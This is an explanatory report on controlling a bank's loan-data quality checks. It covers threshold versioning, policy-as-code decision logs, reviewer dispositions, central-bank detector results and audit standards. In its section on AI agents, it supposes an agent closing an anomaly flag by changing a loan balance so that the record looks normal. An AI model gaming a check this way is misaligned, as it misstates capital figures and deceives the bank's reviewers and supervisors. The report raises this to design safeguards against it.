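The comparison on past data takes little work because the bank has stored a score for every loan and only has to apply the new threshold to those scores. If the new threshold is stricter, the bank can count the errors it would miss, because the old version flagged them and reviewers confirmed them. If the new threshold is looser, it flags additional loans that nobody has checked, so people need to review a sample of them before the bank can estimate how many more errors it would find.

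The parallel run tests whether the new version loads properly and behaves as expected on current data. Running it in a test environment also puts borrowers' details in that environment. Malta's financial supervisor, the MFSA, advises firms in *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* to use only anonymised or pseudonymised data outside production. The bank could replace names and loan numbers with codes, or run both versions in production and hide the new flags from reviewers.

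Not every change needs ten nights. The preamble to the DORA standards warns that changes of any size carry inherent risks, but the Prudential Regulation Authority expects the depth of a review to match the materiality of the change and leaves firms to set the criteria. For the loan file, correcting a typo in a severity label could require only one independent approval, while any change that lowers recall or stops a check would need the full procedure.

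Restoring the old version doesn't correct the nightly runs made under the withdrawn one. If the bank withdraws a threshold after a week, it should apply the old one to that week's stored scores and review the loans that the old threshold flags and the withdrawn one didn't. If someone has retrained the forest in the meantime, the bank also has to check that the old threshold still suits it.

**The emergency route** should be narrow. Two named people on call could suspend a check or change a threshold for up to 72 hours, and the software would then restore the approved version automatically. The DORA standards require firms to document, re-evaluate and approve emergency changes, including workarounds, after making them. That review should cover both the reason for the change and the loans that passed while the check was suspended or weakened. If a team uses the emergency route every month,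 it is probably doing so to avoid the normal route.

Supervisors also have to switch off faulty checks. The EBA (2026), the EU's banking authority, updates the validation rules for banks' supervisory reports every quarter and lists those it has deactivated because of inaccuracies or IT problems, those it has reactivated and those whose severity has changed. In December 2025, it also announced a hotfix to one release of its reporting framework for January 2026 (EBA, 2025). The EBA reminds national authorities not to validate data formally against deactivated rules. A bank's other systems may likewise keep applying an old copy of a policy, so the register should list every system that uses each version.

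### Version 13

Suppose the invented bank's data-quality team proposes replacing policy version 12 with version 13, and the only change is to lower the p-value cut-off from 0.005 to 0.002.

| | Version 12 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good loans flagged | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Good loans flagged | about 1,000 | about 400 |
| Wrong records flagged | 80 | 70 |
| Total flags | about 1,080 | about 470 |
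| Precision | 7.4% | about 15% |
| Recall | 80% | 70% |
| Missed errors | 20 | 30 |
| Review time at four minutes a flag | 72 hours | about 31 hours |

A proposal could accurately describe this as doubling precision and saving 41 hours of work a night. It would be just as accurate to describe it as a 50% increase in missed errors. The approver needs both figures, and then needs to know which errors the bank would lose. Suppose tests give this breakdown:

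| Kind of error | Wrong records | Found by version 12 | Found by version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance 100 times too large | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Accounting stage doesn't fit days past due | 40 | 34 | 32 |
| Company recorded as a retail borrower | 30 | 16 | 8 |

Eight of the ten lost errors are misclassified companies, a type of error that version 13 finds only half as often as version 12. If each were like loan 48213, the €800,000 loan in the lineage example, the eight would understate risk-weighted assets by €1.6 million and the capital requirement by €128,000. These amounts are small for most banks, but the forest gives an unchanged loan much the same score every night, so it would probably keep missing the same loans. If new errors arrived each night and nobody corrected them at the source, the total would grow until the end of the quarter.

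The approver should also ask how many flags the reviewers can check in a day. Five reviewers working eight hours can check 600. If they take version 12's 1,080 flags in random order, they will find about 44 of the 80 errors, compared with 70 if they check all of version 13's flags. If they start with the lowest p-values, they will find at least as many errors with version 12, because its first 470 flags are the same loans that version 13 flags. Sorting the list by p-value may therefore solve the problem without a new threshold.

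The team can check part of the proposal against past data. If reviewers confirmed 1,600 errors under version 12 over the last 20 nights, about 1,400 of them should have p-values of 0.002 or less. Version 13 should flag only loans that version 12 flagged on the same night. If it flags any others, the team has changed something other than the threshold.

A compromise would be to keep the 0.005 cut-off for loans above €500,000. If there are 10,000 of them, this would add about 30 good loans to the list, or two hours of review, and would recover the costliest errors. An approver who accepts version 13 while the team prepares this change might write:

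> I approved this version on 12 March for runs from 16 March, for use only with code 4.2 and forest 8. I accept about ten more missed errors a night, mostly companies recorded as retail borrowers, because reviewers currently leave 480 flags unread. Version 12 must be restored if nightly flags fall below 350 or rise above 600. The team must propose a separate cut-off for large loans by 30 April.

The bank should store this with the approver's name, the policy file's hash and the test results the approver saw. "Approved, see email" would be enough for a change log, but an assurer couldn't tell from it whether the approver knew about the extra missed errors.

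### When a policy applied and when the bank recorded it

A policy register needs to show the period in which each version applied and the day on which the bank recorded that period. Database designers call such a record bitemporal.

Suppose the bank recorded in its register on 12 March that version 13 would replace version 12 from the run of 16 March. On 20 March, staff discover that an update failed and that the runs of 16 and 17 March still used version 12. They correct the register so that version 13 applies from 18 March. Anyone who checked which policy governed those two runs before the correction would have found version 13, but anyone who checks afterwards will find version 12.

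| Run | As known on 10 March | As known on 19 March | As known on 25 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Version 12 | Version 12 | Version 12 |
| 17 March | Version 12 | Version 13 | Version 12 |
| 19 March | Version 12 | Version 13 | Version 13 |

A manager who told the risk committee on 19 March that version 13 had governed the 17 March run was wrong, but relied on what the register showed at the time. If staff had overwritten the old entry, an assurer would be unable to tell whether the manager had made an honest mistake or knowingly misled the committee.

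To produce these answers, the bank gives every entry four dates: the dates of the first and last runs it covers, the date the bank recorded it and the date a later entry replaced it. Staff add new entries and edit old ones only to fill in the replacement date. Every morning, the bank should also compare the register with the policy version in the latest run record. This check would have exposed the failed update after one night instead of four.

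US supervisors' own checks show why the date a rule takes effect and the date it is published both matter. The FFIEC (2026) publishes the tests it applies to banks' market-risk reports, each with a start date, an end date (31 December 9999 if none is planned), a description and a formula that software can use. Eight tests are labelled "Revised" and have a start date of 30 June 2026, but the list is dated 7 July. A bank that checked its draft figures on 3 July might have used the old tests, unless it had received the changes another way.

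All eight revised tests allow a difference of $50,000. Two similar tests that compare the same total with other reports are unchanged and allow only $1,000. The revision may have widened the tolerance, but the new list doesn't include the earlier wording, so a reader needs the previous list to find out. The invented bank should keep the full text of every policy version, because an assurer can't tell from a label such as "revised" whether a check became weaker.

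### Policy as code

A bank can write its policy in a form that software executes directly and store it in a version-control system, which keeps every past state of a file and the name of whoever changed it. This approach, known as policy as code, avoids the gap that opens when a written policy has one threshold and the software another. For version 13, the central rule is short:

```rego
package loanfile

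default flag := false

flag if input.p_value <= 0.002
```

The language is Rego, used by Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that applies rules on behalf of other software. The loan pipeline would send it a loan's p-value and receive true or false. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* explains how the program can record every such answer. A shortened entry for one loan might look like this:

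```json
{
  "decision_id": "6d1f0b7e-52c4-4a0e-9b43-1c7de2a85f06",
  "bundles": {"loan_policy": {"revision": "13"}},
  "path": "loanfile/flag",
  "input": {"run": "2026-03-18", "loan": 107544,
            "detector": "forest-8", "p_value": 0.003},
  "result": false,
  "timestamp": "2026-03-18T02:14:09Z"
}
```

A bundle is the package of rules the program has loaded, and the revision identifies its version when the decision was made. An assurer can see from this entry alone that version 13 left the loan unflagged and that version 12 would have flagged it. Revisions also show if the policy changed during a run, since some loans would then have revision 12 and others revision 13.

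The bank has to configure the log carefully. In the code reference for an older release, Open Policy Agent's *package logs*, the revision is an optional field that the program leaves out when it is empty, so the bank must set it for every bundle. Decisions can also be missing:

- A drop rule tells the program not to log certain decisions. Someone could use one to remove every loan that the policy didn't flag, which are the decisions an assurer needs when looking for missed errors.
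- A rate limit discards entries above a set number per second. If the pipeline asks about 200,000 loans in 100 seconds and the limit is 1,000 a second, half the entries will disappear.
- Masking rules erase or replace sensitive fields before the program sends the log. The entry lists the fields affected, but nobody can repeat the decision without the original p-value.
- Some rules fetch outside information, such as a list of exempt products, while they run. The program can store what they fetched so that the bank can replay the decision, but it drops this part if the entry is too large.

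Drop rules and masking rules determine what an assurer can later see, so they are part of the policy and need the same approval as a threshold. The bank should also check each night that the log has one entry for every loan.

The loan file may not need a separate log entry for every loan, because one policy governs the whole run. The bank could load the policy once at the start, prevent changes until the run ends, and store the policy's version and hash in the run record. Per-decision logs are more useful when a system runs continuously and its policy can change between transactions. Neither arrangement shows that the policy is good. If the approver accepted a threshold without seeing the errors it missed, the log will still be an accurate record of thousands of decisions based on that threshold.

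### Thresholds that adapt by themselves

Some thresholds change without anyone editing a file. One of BlackRock's checks flags a value outside the minimum and maximum of the previous ten observations, so its limits can move with every new observation. If a wrong value of 500 enters a series that normally stays near 100, the check flags it once. But unless somebody corrects the value, 500 becomes the new maximum, and the check misses another 500 in any of the next ten observations. Saini and colleagues also plan policies that learn their thresholds as markets change.

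When software updates a threshold automatically, the bank can approve the rule that produces the values, since nobody can approve each value in advance. The rule should be part of a numbered policy version that includes the formula, the data it uses, how often it runs, the largest step allowed, and the highest and lowest values allowed. The software then logs each new value with the old one, the time and the data used, so that an assurer can recalculate any value.

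If the software adjusts the threshold to keep flags near 1,080 a night, the number reviewers can handle, it can hide a surge in errors. When a faulty upload adds 2,000 wrong records, the software will make records harder to flag, just when reviewers should be seeing more flags. A target based on the share of known good loans flagged avoids this, because new errors in the file don't affect that share.

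Small automatic changes to a cut-off can add up. If the software may lower the 0.005 cut-off by up to 5% a week, 18 weeks of maximum reductions would bring it to 0.005 × 0.95¹⁸, or just under 0.002. The bank would then have made the same change as version 13 without anyone approving the ten extra missed errors.

In *PS6/23* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to manage the risk that a series of immaterial model recalibrations could add up, unchecked, to a material change that nobody has tested. In SS1/23, it asks firms to test such cumulative changes by comparing model outputs from before and after with actual outcomes.

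The bank should therefore measure each new value against the last one that a person approved, rather than against last week's. It could treat the accumulated change as material, and send it through the full procedure, when any of these happens:

- the cut-off has moved by more than 20% since the last approval;
- recall on a fixed set of planted errors has fallen by three percentage points or more;
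- the bank has lost a quarter of its recall for any one important kind of error;
- the threshold has reached its upper or lower limit.

If the cut-off fell by 5% each week, the 20% limit would trigger a review in the fifth week, when the cut-off had reached about 0.0039. The exact figures are a matter of judgement, but the bank has to choose them before the cut-off starts to move. Recall has a limit for each kind of error because an average can hide a serious loss. For example, version 13 lowers overall recall by ten points but halves it for misclassified companies.

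Some firms told the PRA that recalculating test results automatically after every recalibration would take too much computing power and might be impractical for models such as those used in algorithmic trading. That objection is reasonable for a pricing model that recalibrates all day, but weak for the loan file, where the software only has to compare stored p-values with a new cut-off. Testing a retrained forest takes more computing because the bank has to score the planted errors again. Retraining also creates a new detector version, so the policy should require that test before the new forest replaces the old one.

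## Reviewing flagged records

Under policy version 12, the invented bank's reviewers receive about 1,080 flagged loans a night, and about 80 of them are wrong. The reviewers' decisions determine which figures reach the capital report. The bank later uses them to measure and retrain its detector, so a careless decision can do lasting harm.

### From flag to closure

Loan 48213 is the €800,000 company loan that the ledger lists as retail. Its flag should go through eight steps:

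1. Severity: the software takes it from the policy, which treats an unusual combination of fields as a warning.
2. Hold or release: the policy determines whether the record, the file or only the report waits for a decision. One warning shouldn't stop a file of 200,000 loans.
3. Assignment: the flag goes to someone who knows the product and didn't enter the record. Flags with the same likely cause go to one person.
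4. Evidence: the reviewer sees the record as it arrived, its history, the check that flagged it and the threshold, and can open the loan agreement.
5. Disposition: the reviewer picks a category from a fixed list, writes a reason and names the document that supports it.
6. Second approval: another person confirms any decision above a set amount.
7. Correction at source: the ledger's owner changes the borrower type there.
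8. Closure: the flag closes when a later run shows the corrected value and somebody has listed the reports it affects.

The ECB's *Money Market Statistical Reporting Additional Data Quality Checks* (2024) lists a severity and a response for each check. For example, a trade worth more than ten times its collateral gets a warning and requires no data action.

The bank's policy requires a second person only when someone clears a flag on a loan above €1 million, so one reviewer could decide on loan 48213 alone. But the faulty branch upload may contain 40 similar loans. Correcting each one would add €200,000 to risk-weighted assets, so correcting all 40 would add €8 million. The bank should apply the €1 million limit to the combined effect of a fault, and to corrections as well as clearances.

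Reviewers may not get to every flagged record, so the order matters. *Introducing explainable supervised machine learning into interactive feedback loops for statistical production* (Mougan, Kanellos and colleagues, 2022) describes a ranking that ECB staff tried on a database of about 7 million live securities. They ranked securities by the predicted probability of an error multiplied by the amount outstanding. On a scale where 1 is the ideal order, the ranking scored at least 0.97 for coupon dates. For dividend amounts and one classification field, it scored zero even over the top 1,000 places, because none of those securities needed correcting.

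A weakness of the formula is that it gives a €50 million loan with a 1% chance of being wrong the same priority as a €500,000 loan that is certainly wrong. The invented bank could rank most of its flags this way but reserve part of each day for reviewing smaller loans and new products.

### Four dispositions

| Disposition | Example | What it should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Data error | The ledger lists a company as a retail borrower | Correct the source, check other records from the same upload and list the affected reports |
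| True but unusual value | A borrower really does earn ten times the average | Keep the value and the evidence, and set a date when the confirmation expires |
| Detector fault | The file is correct, but the forest received the balance in cents | Tell the detector's owner, repair the fault and rescore every affected loan |
| Unresolved | The branch hasn't sent the loan agreement | Name an owner and a deadline, estimate the possible effect and keep the case out of the training data |

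Many systems would label both of the middle cases false positives, but they need different responses. Suppressing all flags on high incomes because one borrower's income was genuine would hide real errors. But several similar cases together can reveal a fault in the detector that no single case shows.

Brazil's central bank asked lenders to investigate loans that its isolation forest had flagged, and the lenders confirmed that the data for 27 of them were correct. According to the IFC, most of these involved borrowers earning over R$30,000 a month or loans above R$500,000. Together, they showed that one model didn't suit all borrowers, and the central bank built a separate model for those with high incomes.

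The lenders sent their answers as free text, which the central bank's staff found hard to analyse. The central bank plans to introduce a structured file and wants lenders to explain which business factors made a correct loan stand out. The invented bank would have both structured answers and explanations from the start if its reviewers recorded a fixed category and a written reason.

The Brazilian figures also show why unresolved cases must be reported. The central bank got answers on 206 of the 278 loans the model flagged, and 179 of those 206 loans were wrong, a precision of 87%. Precision would be 64% if the other 72 loans were all correct and 90% if they were all wrong. A bank that excludes unanswered flags from its calculation should publish this range alongside the single figure.

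### Stopping the pipeline or letting it run

In the BlackRock design, a stopped pipeline restarts only when staff have resolved the breach or signed it off as a false alarm. Staff therefore cannot release a file with a small known error and record the error accurately. A reviewer who finds a €200 mistake an hour before the deadline can either hold up every later job or call the mistake a false alarm. The wrong label could then affect later results, because the system's methods include a random forest that learns from past labels which exceptions are real. The invented bank should add a third option, "release with a known error", which requires an estimate of the effect, a named approver and a date for the correction.

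A supervisor can see at once that a report is late and ask why, but an error can mislead everyone for years, as J.P. Morgan SE's risk weights did for 15 quarters. Banks can also revise their reports, and routinely do. *Pre-publication revisions of bank financial statements*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found that 78% of revisions came before publication. Banks that revised more often tended to be riskier later, and those that submitted quickly and efficiently tended to be less risky in the following months. Good management could explain both patterns, so the study is a reason to keep every correction on record, but not to file early or avoid revising.

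The decision to hold a report should depend on how much resolving the open flags could change its figures. Suppose the bank has €30 billion of risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of 15.0%. The ratio falls to 14.9% only if those assets rise by about €200 million, which would take roughly 1,000 loans like 48213. If the bank is well above its minimum ratio, it could reasonably file on time with a few such loans unresolved and correct them afterwards. A wrong entry in the weight table could affect thousands of loans, so even a single flag that points to one would justify holding the report and telling the supervisor why.

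The Bank of Italy has developed a formal rule for a similar choice. When a bank resubmits data on non-performing loans, staff have to weigh users' need for prompt figures against the risk of releasing bad ones. The indicator in *A decision-making rule to detect insufficient data quality* (Cimbali, De Leonardis and colleagues, 2022) combines the number of queries about the data, their severity and how many the reporting bank will probably answer by confirming its figures. It covers only data without serious faults, because such faults would block release anyway.

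In tests, the rule made the same decision in 97% of cases as it would have made if given the banks' actual answers. The predictions were therefore good enough for the rule to use, but the tests don't show whether its decisions to release or block were correct, because the benchmark used the same rule.

### How a deadline turns review into routine

The bank's five reviewers can check only 600 of the 1,080 flags in a day. If the bank requires a disposition for every flag before it files, the reviewers have to cut their average time per flag from four minutes to two minutes and 13 seconds, which may not be enough time to open a loan agreement.

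Clearing flags unread is also a tempting shortcut, because about 93% of the flagged loans are correct. A reviewer who clears everything will be right 93% of the time and will look very productive. An auditor can look for signs of this in the dispositions:

- many clearances in the last hour before filing;
- the same reason copied across unrelated loans;
- decisions without any sign that the reviewer opened the evidence;
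- a lower share of confirmed errors on deadline days than on others.

None of these proves carelessness, since a fault shared by 40 records can justify giving the same reason for each. But the bank should let reviewers leave flags unresolved and tell the approver how many remain, because an accurate count of 480 unread flags is more useful than 1,080 clearances that nobody can rely on.

### What central banks learned by asking

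Central banks have unusually good evidence of how well detectors work, because they can ask the bank that reported a figure whether it is right. Zambuto, Arcuti and colleagues explain in *Application of classification algorithms for the assessment of confirmation to quality remarks* that when the Bank of Italy queries an anomaly, the reporting bank confirms or revises its data. Years of these answers give the central bank a history of each bank's errors.

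*Applying artificial intelligence to support regulatory reporting management* (Benedetto, Crestini and colleagues, 2025), a review of nine projects at the Bank of Italy, describes a method called "learning from revisions". The model predicts a range for each bank's outstanding loans to companies and households, then adjusts the range by the bank's "imprecision rate", which reflects all its past errors and revisions. Banks with frequent errors therefore face stricter limits. Benedetto and colleagues report better detection and fewer false flags than with traditional methods, but give no rates.

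The adjustment favors banks with few revisions, but a bank may have few because its data are accurate or because nobody has found its errors. The adjustment could therefore treat a bank that looks hard for its own mistakes more strictly than one that doesn't.

Other projects have published the share of queried values that proved wrong. *Quality checks on granular banking data* (Zambuto, 2019) tested a model on the number of debit cards that 213 Italian banks had issued in each province. *Enhancing data quality controls on money market transactional data* (Boscariol, Ferreira and Accornero) compared four methods that the ECB ran every day on unsecured money-market trades, using results from 2020 to 2023.

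| Source | Data | Method | Share of answered queries that proved wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFC | Brazilian loans repaid from wages | Isolation forest | 87% |
| Zambuto | Debit cards in Italy | Quantile regression forest | 64% to 78% |
| Benedetto and colleagues | Changed identifiers of insurers' assets | Random forest | About 60% |
| Boscariol and colleagues | Money-market trades | Regression | 17% |
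| Boscariol and colleagues | Money-market trades | XGBoost, trained on known errors | 15% |
| Boscariol and colleagues | Money-market trades | HDBSCAN, a clustering method | 6.3% |
| Boscariol and colleagues | Money-market trades | Isolation forest | 1.7% |

The isolation forest produced both the best result and the worst. In Brazil it found gross errors, including an interest rate of 9,999%, a loan term of 68 years and an income of about R$2 trillion. The ECB's trades had already been through other daily checks, and known errors made up only 0.03% of the training data. The ECB also investigated up to four of the highest-scoring trades every day, even when none looked suspicious, which guaranteed false alarms on quiet days. The precision of one institution's detector is therefore a poor guide to another's, even when both use the same algorithm.

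In Zambuto's results, a model using a range meant to contain 98% of normal values flagged 373 figures, and banks revised 289. With a looser threshold, a 95% range, it flagged 489 and banks revised 312. The 116 extra flags found only 23 more errors, a precision of 20%, although precision across all flags was still 64%. The invented bank should assess the extra flags separately when it considers a looser threshold.

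Precision also changes over time. After the ECB began raising interest rates in the summer of 2022, the regression became better at finding errors, and over half of the trades it flagged in the second and third quarters of 2023 were indeed wrong. Boscariol and colleagues attribute the later fall in this share to the investigations, which had led banks to report more accurately. If they are right, a drop in precision can be a sign that reporting has improved. XGBoost's precision peaked at 37% in the second quarter of 2022 and then declined for reasons that the ECB was still investigating.

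Newer ECB work uses more complex models. *Variational autoencoders for multivariate time-series outlier detection* tests neural networks that compress and then reconstruct euro area banks' balance sheets, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an anomaly. A large error means that a balance sheet is unusual, but only the bank can establish whether the figures are wrong.

### How reliable reviewers are

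A reporting bank's confirmation doesn't prove that a flagged record is correct, so somebody has to judge the confirmation. Data managers do this at the Bank of Italy, and Benedetto and colleagues acknowledge that these managers may treat similar cases differently over time and between banks.

Zambuto and colleagues trained a model to copy these decisions. It uses the bank's written explanation, the type of check and the reporting behaviour of the whole banking system. On recurring cases it performed about as well as the data managers, and sometimes better. But a model trained on reviewers' decisions can also learn their mistakes, and whether it outperforms them can be judged only if an independent person has established the right answers.

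The invented bank can measure consistency by giving the same flags to two reviewers who can't see each other's decisions. Simple agreement would be misleading here. If each reviewer marked 7.4% of the flags as errors at random, they would still agree on about 86% of them, mostly by clearing the same correct loans. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

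If the two reviewers agree on 94% of flags, kappa is (0.94 − 0.863) / (1 − 0.863), or about 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. The bank should then read the cases where the reviewers disagreed, since an unclear rule could be the cause.

Long lists with few real problems are hard for people to review. The Italian stock exchange published around 25,000 notices in 2020, and about 4,000 contained information that the Bank of Italy needed for its securities database. Staff had to check more than 100 notices a day. Benedetto and colleagues report that a simple statistical model selected the relevant ones better than staff did. Alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention as false alarms accumulate, may explain this, but the model may also have been better at the task than attentive staff, and the comparison can't show which. The share of flags worth finding in the loan file is less than half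 the share of relevant notices in the Italian example.

Saini and colleagues say that filling in missing values reduces alert fatigue, but they didn't measure how reviewers behaved, and the claim rests on their doubtful imputation table. The ECB's limit of four investigations a day addresses alert fatigue more directly, but another check has to catch any errors left uninvestigated once the limit is reached.

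Experiments have found that people can trust software too much or too little. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, some with a reliable but imperfect automated aid and others with only the instruments. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it were more likely to miss the event than those with only the instruments. A reviewer may likewise check the field the detector highlights and overlook an error in the next one.

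Auditors can also give AI-generated evidence too little weight. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. Those who believed it came from their firm's AI system proposed smaller adjustments than those who believed it came from a human specialist. For the loan file, this suggests reviewers should see the underlying evidence, such as the loan agreement, before the detector's score.

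### Do explanations improve decisions?

Feature attributions show how much each field contributed to a score. The ECB produced them with LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of a record, scores them and fits a simple model to the results. Boscariol and colleagues wanted to make investigations easier, but they don't report testing whether investigators made better decisions with the attributions.

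One of their design choices could mislead a reviewer. They kept only the factors that supported the flag, to make the message more straightforward. In their worked example, which uses artificial data, three underlying factors have weights of 0.02, −0.1 and 0.3, and the negative one counts against the flag. Without it, field B appears to supply 11.25% of the case for an anomaly. Field B makes up 30%, 60% and 10% of the three factors, so its full contribution is:

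0.3 × 0.02 + 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.3 = −0.024

On balance, field B is a reason to think the record is normal, yet the reviewer sees it as evidence of an error.

The explanations for HDBSCAN were even more indirect. LIME couldn't explain that method, so the ECB trained a second model to imitate its flags and explained that model instead. The regression needed no separate explanation tool. It flags a trade when the interest rate is far from the rate it predicts for that bank, counterparty, maturity and amount, which an investigator can check directly. It also had the highest share of confirmed errors.

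Evidence from outside finance suggests caution about showing reviewers an AI's explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the team did no better than when people saw the answers without explanations. Reviewers of loan records have documents to check against, so explanations could affect them differently.

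The invented bank can test this with flagged records that it already knows to be good or wrong. It would show explanations to half the reviewers, then compare their decisions and stated confidence with those of the other half. It has to count wrong and good records separately. Suppose that with explanations, reviewers identify 90% of wrong records instead of 80%, but also mark 15% of good records as errors instead of 5%. On a normal night's list, they would find eight more errors and make 100 more false corrections. If reviewers become more confident but no more accurate, the bank should drop the attributions and show plain comparisons, such as "this balance is 100 times last month's".

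### What the labels teach the detector

Each disposition labels a flagged loan "wrong" or "correct", and the bank can use these labels to train a supervised detector. But unflagged loans get no labels. If the bank treats them all as correct, it trains the new detector to miss the same kinds of errors the old one missed.

Version 12 finds every balance that is 100 times too large but misses nearly half of the companies recorded as retail borrowers. In the training data, the wrong balances would all be labelled correctly, but the missed companies would be labelled as good loans. The new detector would probably get better at finding wrong balances, which a simple rule can catch anyway, and worse at finding misclassified companies, though its measured precision could still rise.

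The source of the labels can greatly affect how well a model detects errors. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on a log of over a million past changes to the ECB's securities database, most of which staff had made with a tool for correcting many records at once. The model learned to recognise the errors that people fix in bulk. When they tested it on corrections that staff had made in the tool for reviewing individual exceptions, precision and recall both fell to zero for three of seven types of error. The drop was most striking for issue dates, where the model had a precision of 96% and a recall of 67% on the full test data.

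At the Brazilian central bank, precision rose from 87% to 97% after the redesign, but the IFC reports that the bank measured this on the loans that lenders had already checked. These included the false positives that had prompted the redesign. The first model had flagged all of these loans, so the figures don't cover errors that it missed.

Feedback can also remove flags before anyone sees them. The ECB's process drops a flagged trade from review if it closely resembles earlier trades that banks confirmed as correct. This saves work, but if a bank once confirmed a wrong trade, similar errors may never reach an investigator. The invented bank should let confirmations expire and send a few suppressed flags to reviewers each month.

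The main remedy is to review some records that the detector didn't flag. Only about one unflagged loan in 10,000 is wrong, so a small random sample will usually contain no errors. The bank could review more loans where errors are more likely, such as those just below the threshold or from a new branch system, and add a random group to catch errors nobody expected. It has to record each loan's chance of being selected, because otherwise it can't use the results to estimate errors in the whole file.

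The ECB also takes labels from material revisions that banks send without being asked about a particular trade. It keeps only some of each group of closely linked revisions, so that one technical fault doesn't dominate the training data. Other labels come from data users, who report errors that the software didn't flag. *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (2021) explains that ECB staff first verify that the algorithm really missed the problem. In the invented bank, an analyst who finds a wrong risk weight in June should be able to report it to the team that retrains the forest.

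### Corrections by AI agents

An AI agent could do much of the review of loan 48213: find the loan agreement, notice that the borrower is a company, propose a new borrower type and list the reports to correct. Whether it should also change the ledger is a separate question.

*A neural network-based framework for enterprise financial error correction* argues that the safest and most realistic method is to detect, flag and review suspect records rather than rewrite ledgers automatically. This is sensible, but it can't be tested with the study's data, because each of the 6,919 records is labelled abnormal if the company defaulted, and a company in default can have accurate accounts.

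An agent can also make a flag disappear without correcting the error. The forest flagged loan 48213 partly because €800,000 is a large balance for a retail borrower. If an agent changed the balance to €80,000, the loan would look normal, but its contribution to risk-weighted assets would fall from €600,000 to €60,000, when it should be €800,000. The bank should therefore never accept a lower anomaly score as proof that a correction is right, and it shouldn't reward an agent for the number of flags it closes.

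| Task | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collect documents, group flags and draft a reason | Agent | A reviewer can check the result before it affects any figure |
| Remove an identical second copy of a loan from the working file | Agent, within a nightly limit | The rule has one clear answer and the bank can restore the copy |
| Change a balance, borrower type or risk weight at source | Person, after the agent's proposal | The change affects reports and may need judgement |
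| Clear a material flag or release a report with a known error | Person | Somebody has to accept the consequences |
| Change a threshold or the agent's own permissions | Person outside the review team | The agent would otherwise control its own checks |

For every proposal, the bank should store the old and new values, the documents the agent used, the agent's version and the approver's decision. It should also stop the agent automatically if one night's corrections exceed a set number or would change risk-weighted assets by more than a set amount.

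Approval is a weak safeguard if it becomes routine. If an agent proposes 80 corrections and 95% are right, a person who approves them all without checking will let four new errors into the ledger. Approvers need enough time to open the source document for each material change. Batch corrections need particular care because the upload that misclassified loan 48213 may also contain genuine retail borrowers. An agent that changed all 40 loans in the same way would give those borrowers the wrong risk weight.

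## Testing whether the whole control works

Suppose the example bank's internal auditor has to decide whether the loan-file checks worked over 365 nightly runs under policy version 12. The bank has run records, lineage, approvals and dispositions, but the staff and systems being audited produced nearly all of them, so the auditor has to test these records before relying on them. The auditor then has to estimate how many errors the checks missed.

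### Design and operation

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard for auditing internal control over financial reporting, *AS 2201*, requires separate tests of a control's design and its operation. A design test checks whether the control would catch important errors if competent people ran it exactly as described. An operating test checks whether competent people did run it that way.

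The isolation forest finds only 16 of the 30 companies recorded as retail borrowers, a design weakness that would remain even if all 365 runs went perfectly. If the null check can catch every blank risk weight but didn't run on 31 December, it failed in operation despite its sound design. The PCAOB judges the severity of a weakness by the misstatement it could let through, whether or not one has occurred, so the auditor can call a weakness serious without finding a wrong capital report.

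A walkthrough is a good way to start testing the control's design. The auditor follows one loan from the agreement to the report, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and asks people at each step what they do when a check fails. Their answers aren't enough evidence on their own. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily provide, from least to most: asking staff, watching them work, reading documents, and performing the control again.

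An external auditor's opinion on internal control applies to a single date. If the bank replaced a weak policy in October, the external auditor might need to test only the new one, provided it had been in effect for long enough. The internal auditor would still have to test the old one, because it applied to the first three quarterly capital reports.

### What standards require of system-generated evidence

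The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) update the rules for auditors who use software to analyse electronic data. They apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so audits of calendar year 2026 are among the first they cover. Three of their requirements suit an internal test of the loan file, although the amendments bind only external auditors and don't deal with AI specifically.

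Auditors must test whether information the company produced is accurate and complete, or test the controls that make it so. They must also decide whether it is detailed enough for their purpose. To test one night's list of 1,080 flags, the auditor can apply the approved threshold to the stored scores and check whether the same loans are flagged. A dashboard that gives only the number of flags would not be detailed enough for testing individual decisions.

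**Electronic information from outside.** The bank gets its collateral values from a vendor, so the auditor has to understand their source and what the bank did to them, then either compare them with the originals or test the bank's controls over them. The PCAOB accepts that reformatting a date may be harmless, while deleting or improperly altering important fields is not. Its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets auditors skip the separate test if there is no more than a remote chance that the company's changes made the information unreliable. That would be hard to argue for a pipeline that fills in missing values. PCAOB staff added worked examples in October 2025, according to the Auditor Liability Bulletin's *PCAOB Staff Issues Guidance on Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025).

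If an auditor's own test picks out unusual transactions, the auditor must investigate whether they indicate misstatements or weak controls. An auditor who tests only selected items must also consider whether the untested items could contain a material misstatement. The bank faces the same question about its 198,920 unflagged loans.

Poor documentation of an audit tool can be a deficiency even when the tool's results are right. An article from CalCPA, the California accountants' society, reports that PCAOB inspectors have faulted firms for using AI-based anomaly detection without documenting how they calibrated it, what data it used or how they assessed false positives. The article doesn't identify the inspection reports. It also reports that a PCAOB board member warned that excessive demands for model documentation could make AI-assisted tests costlier to defend than manual sampling.

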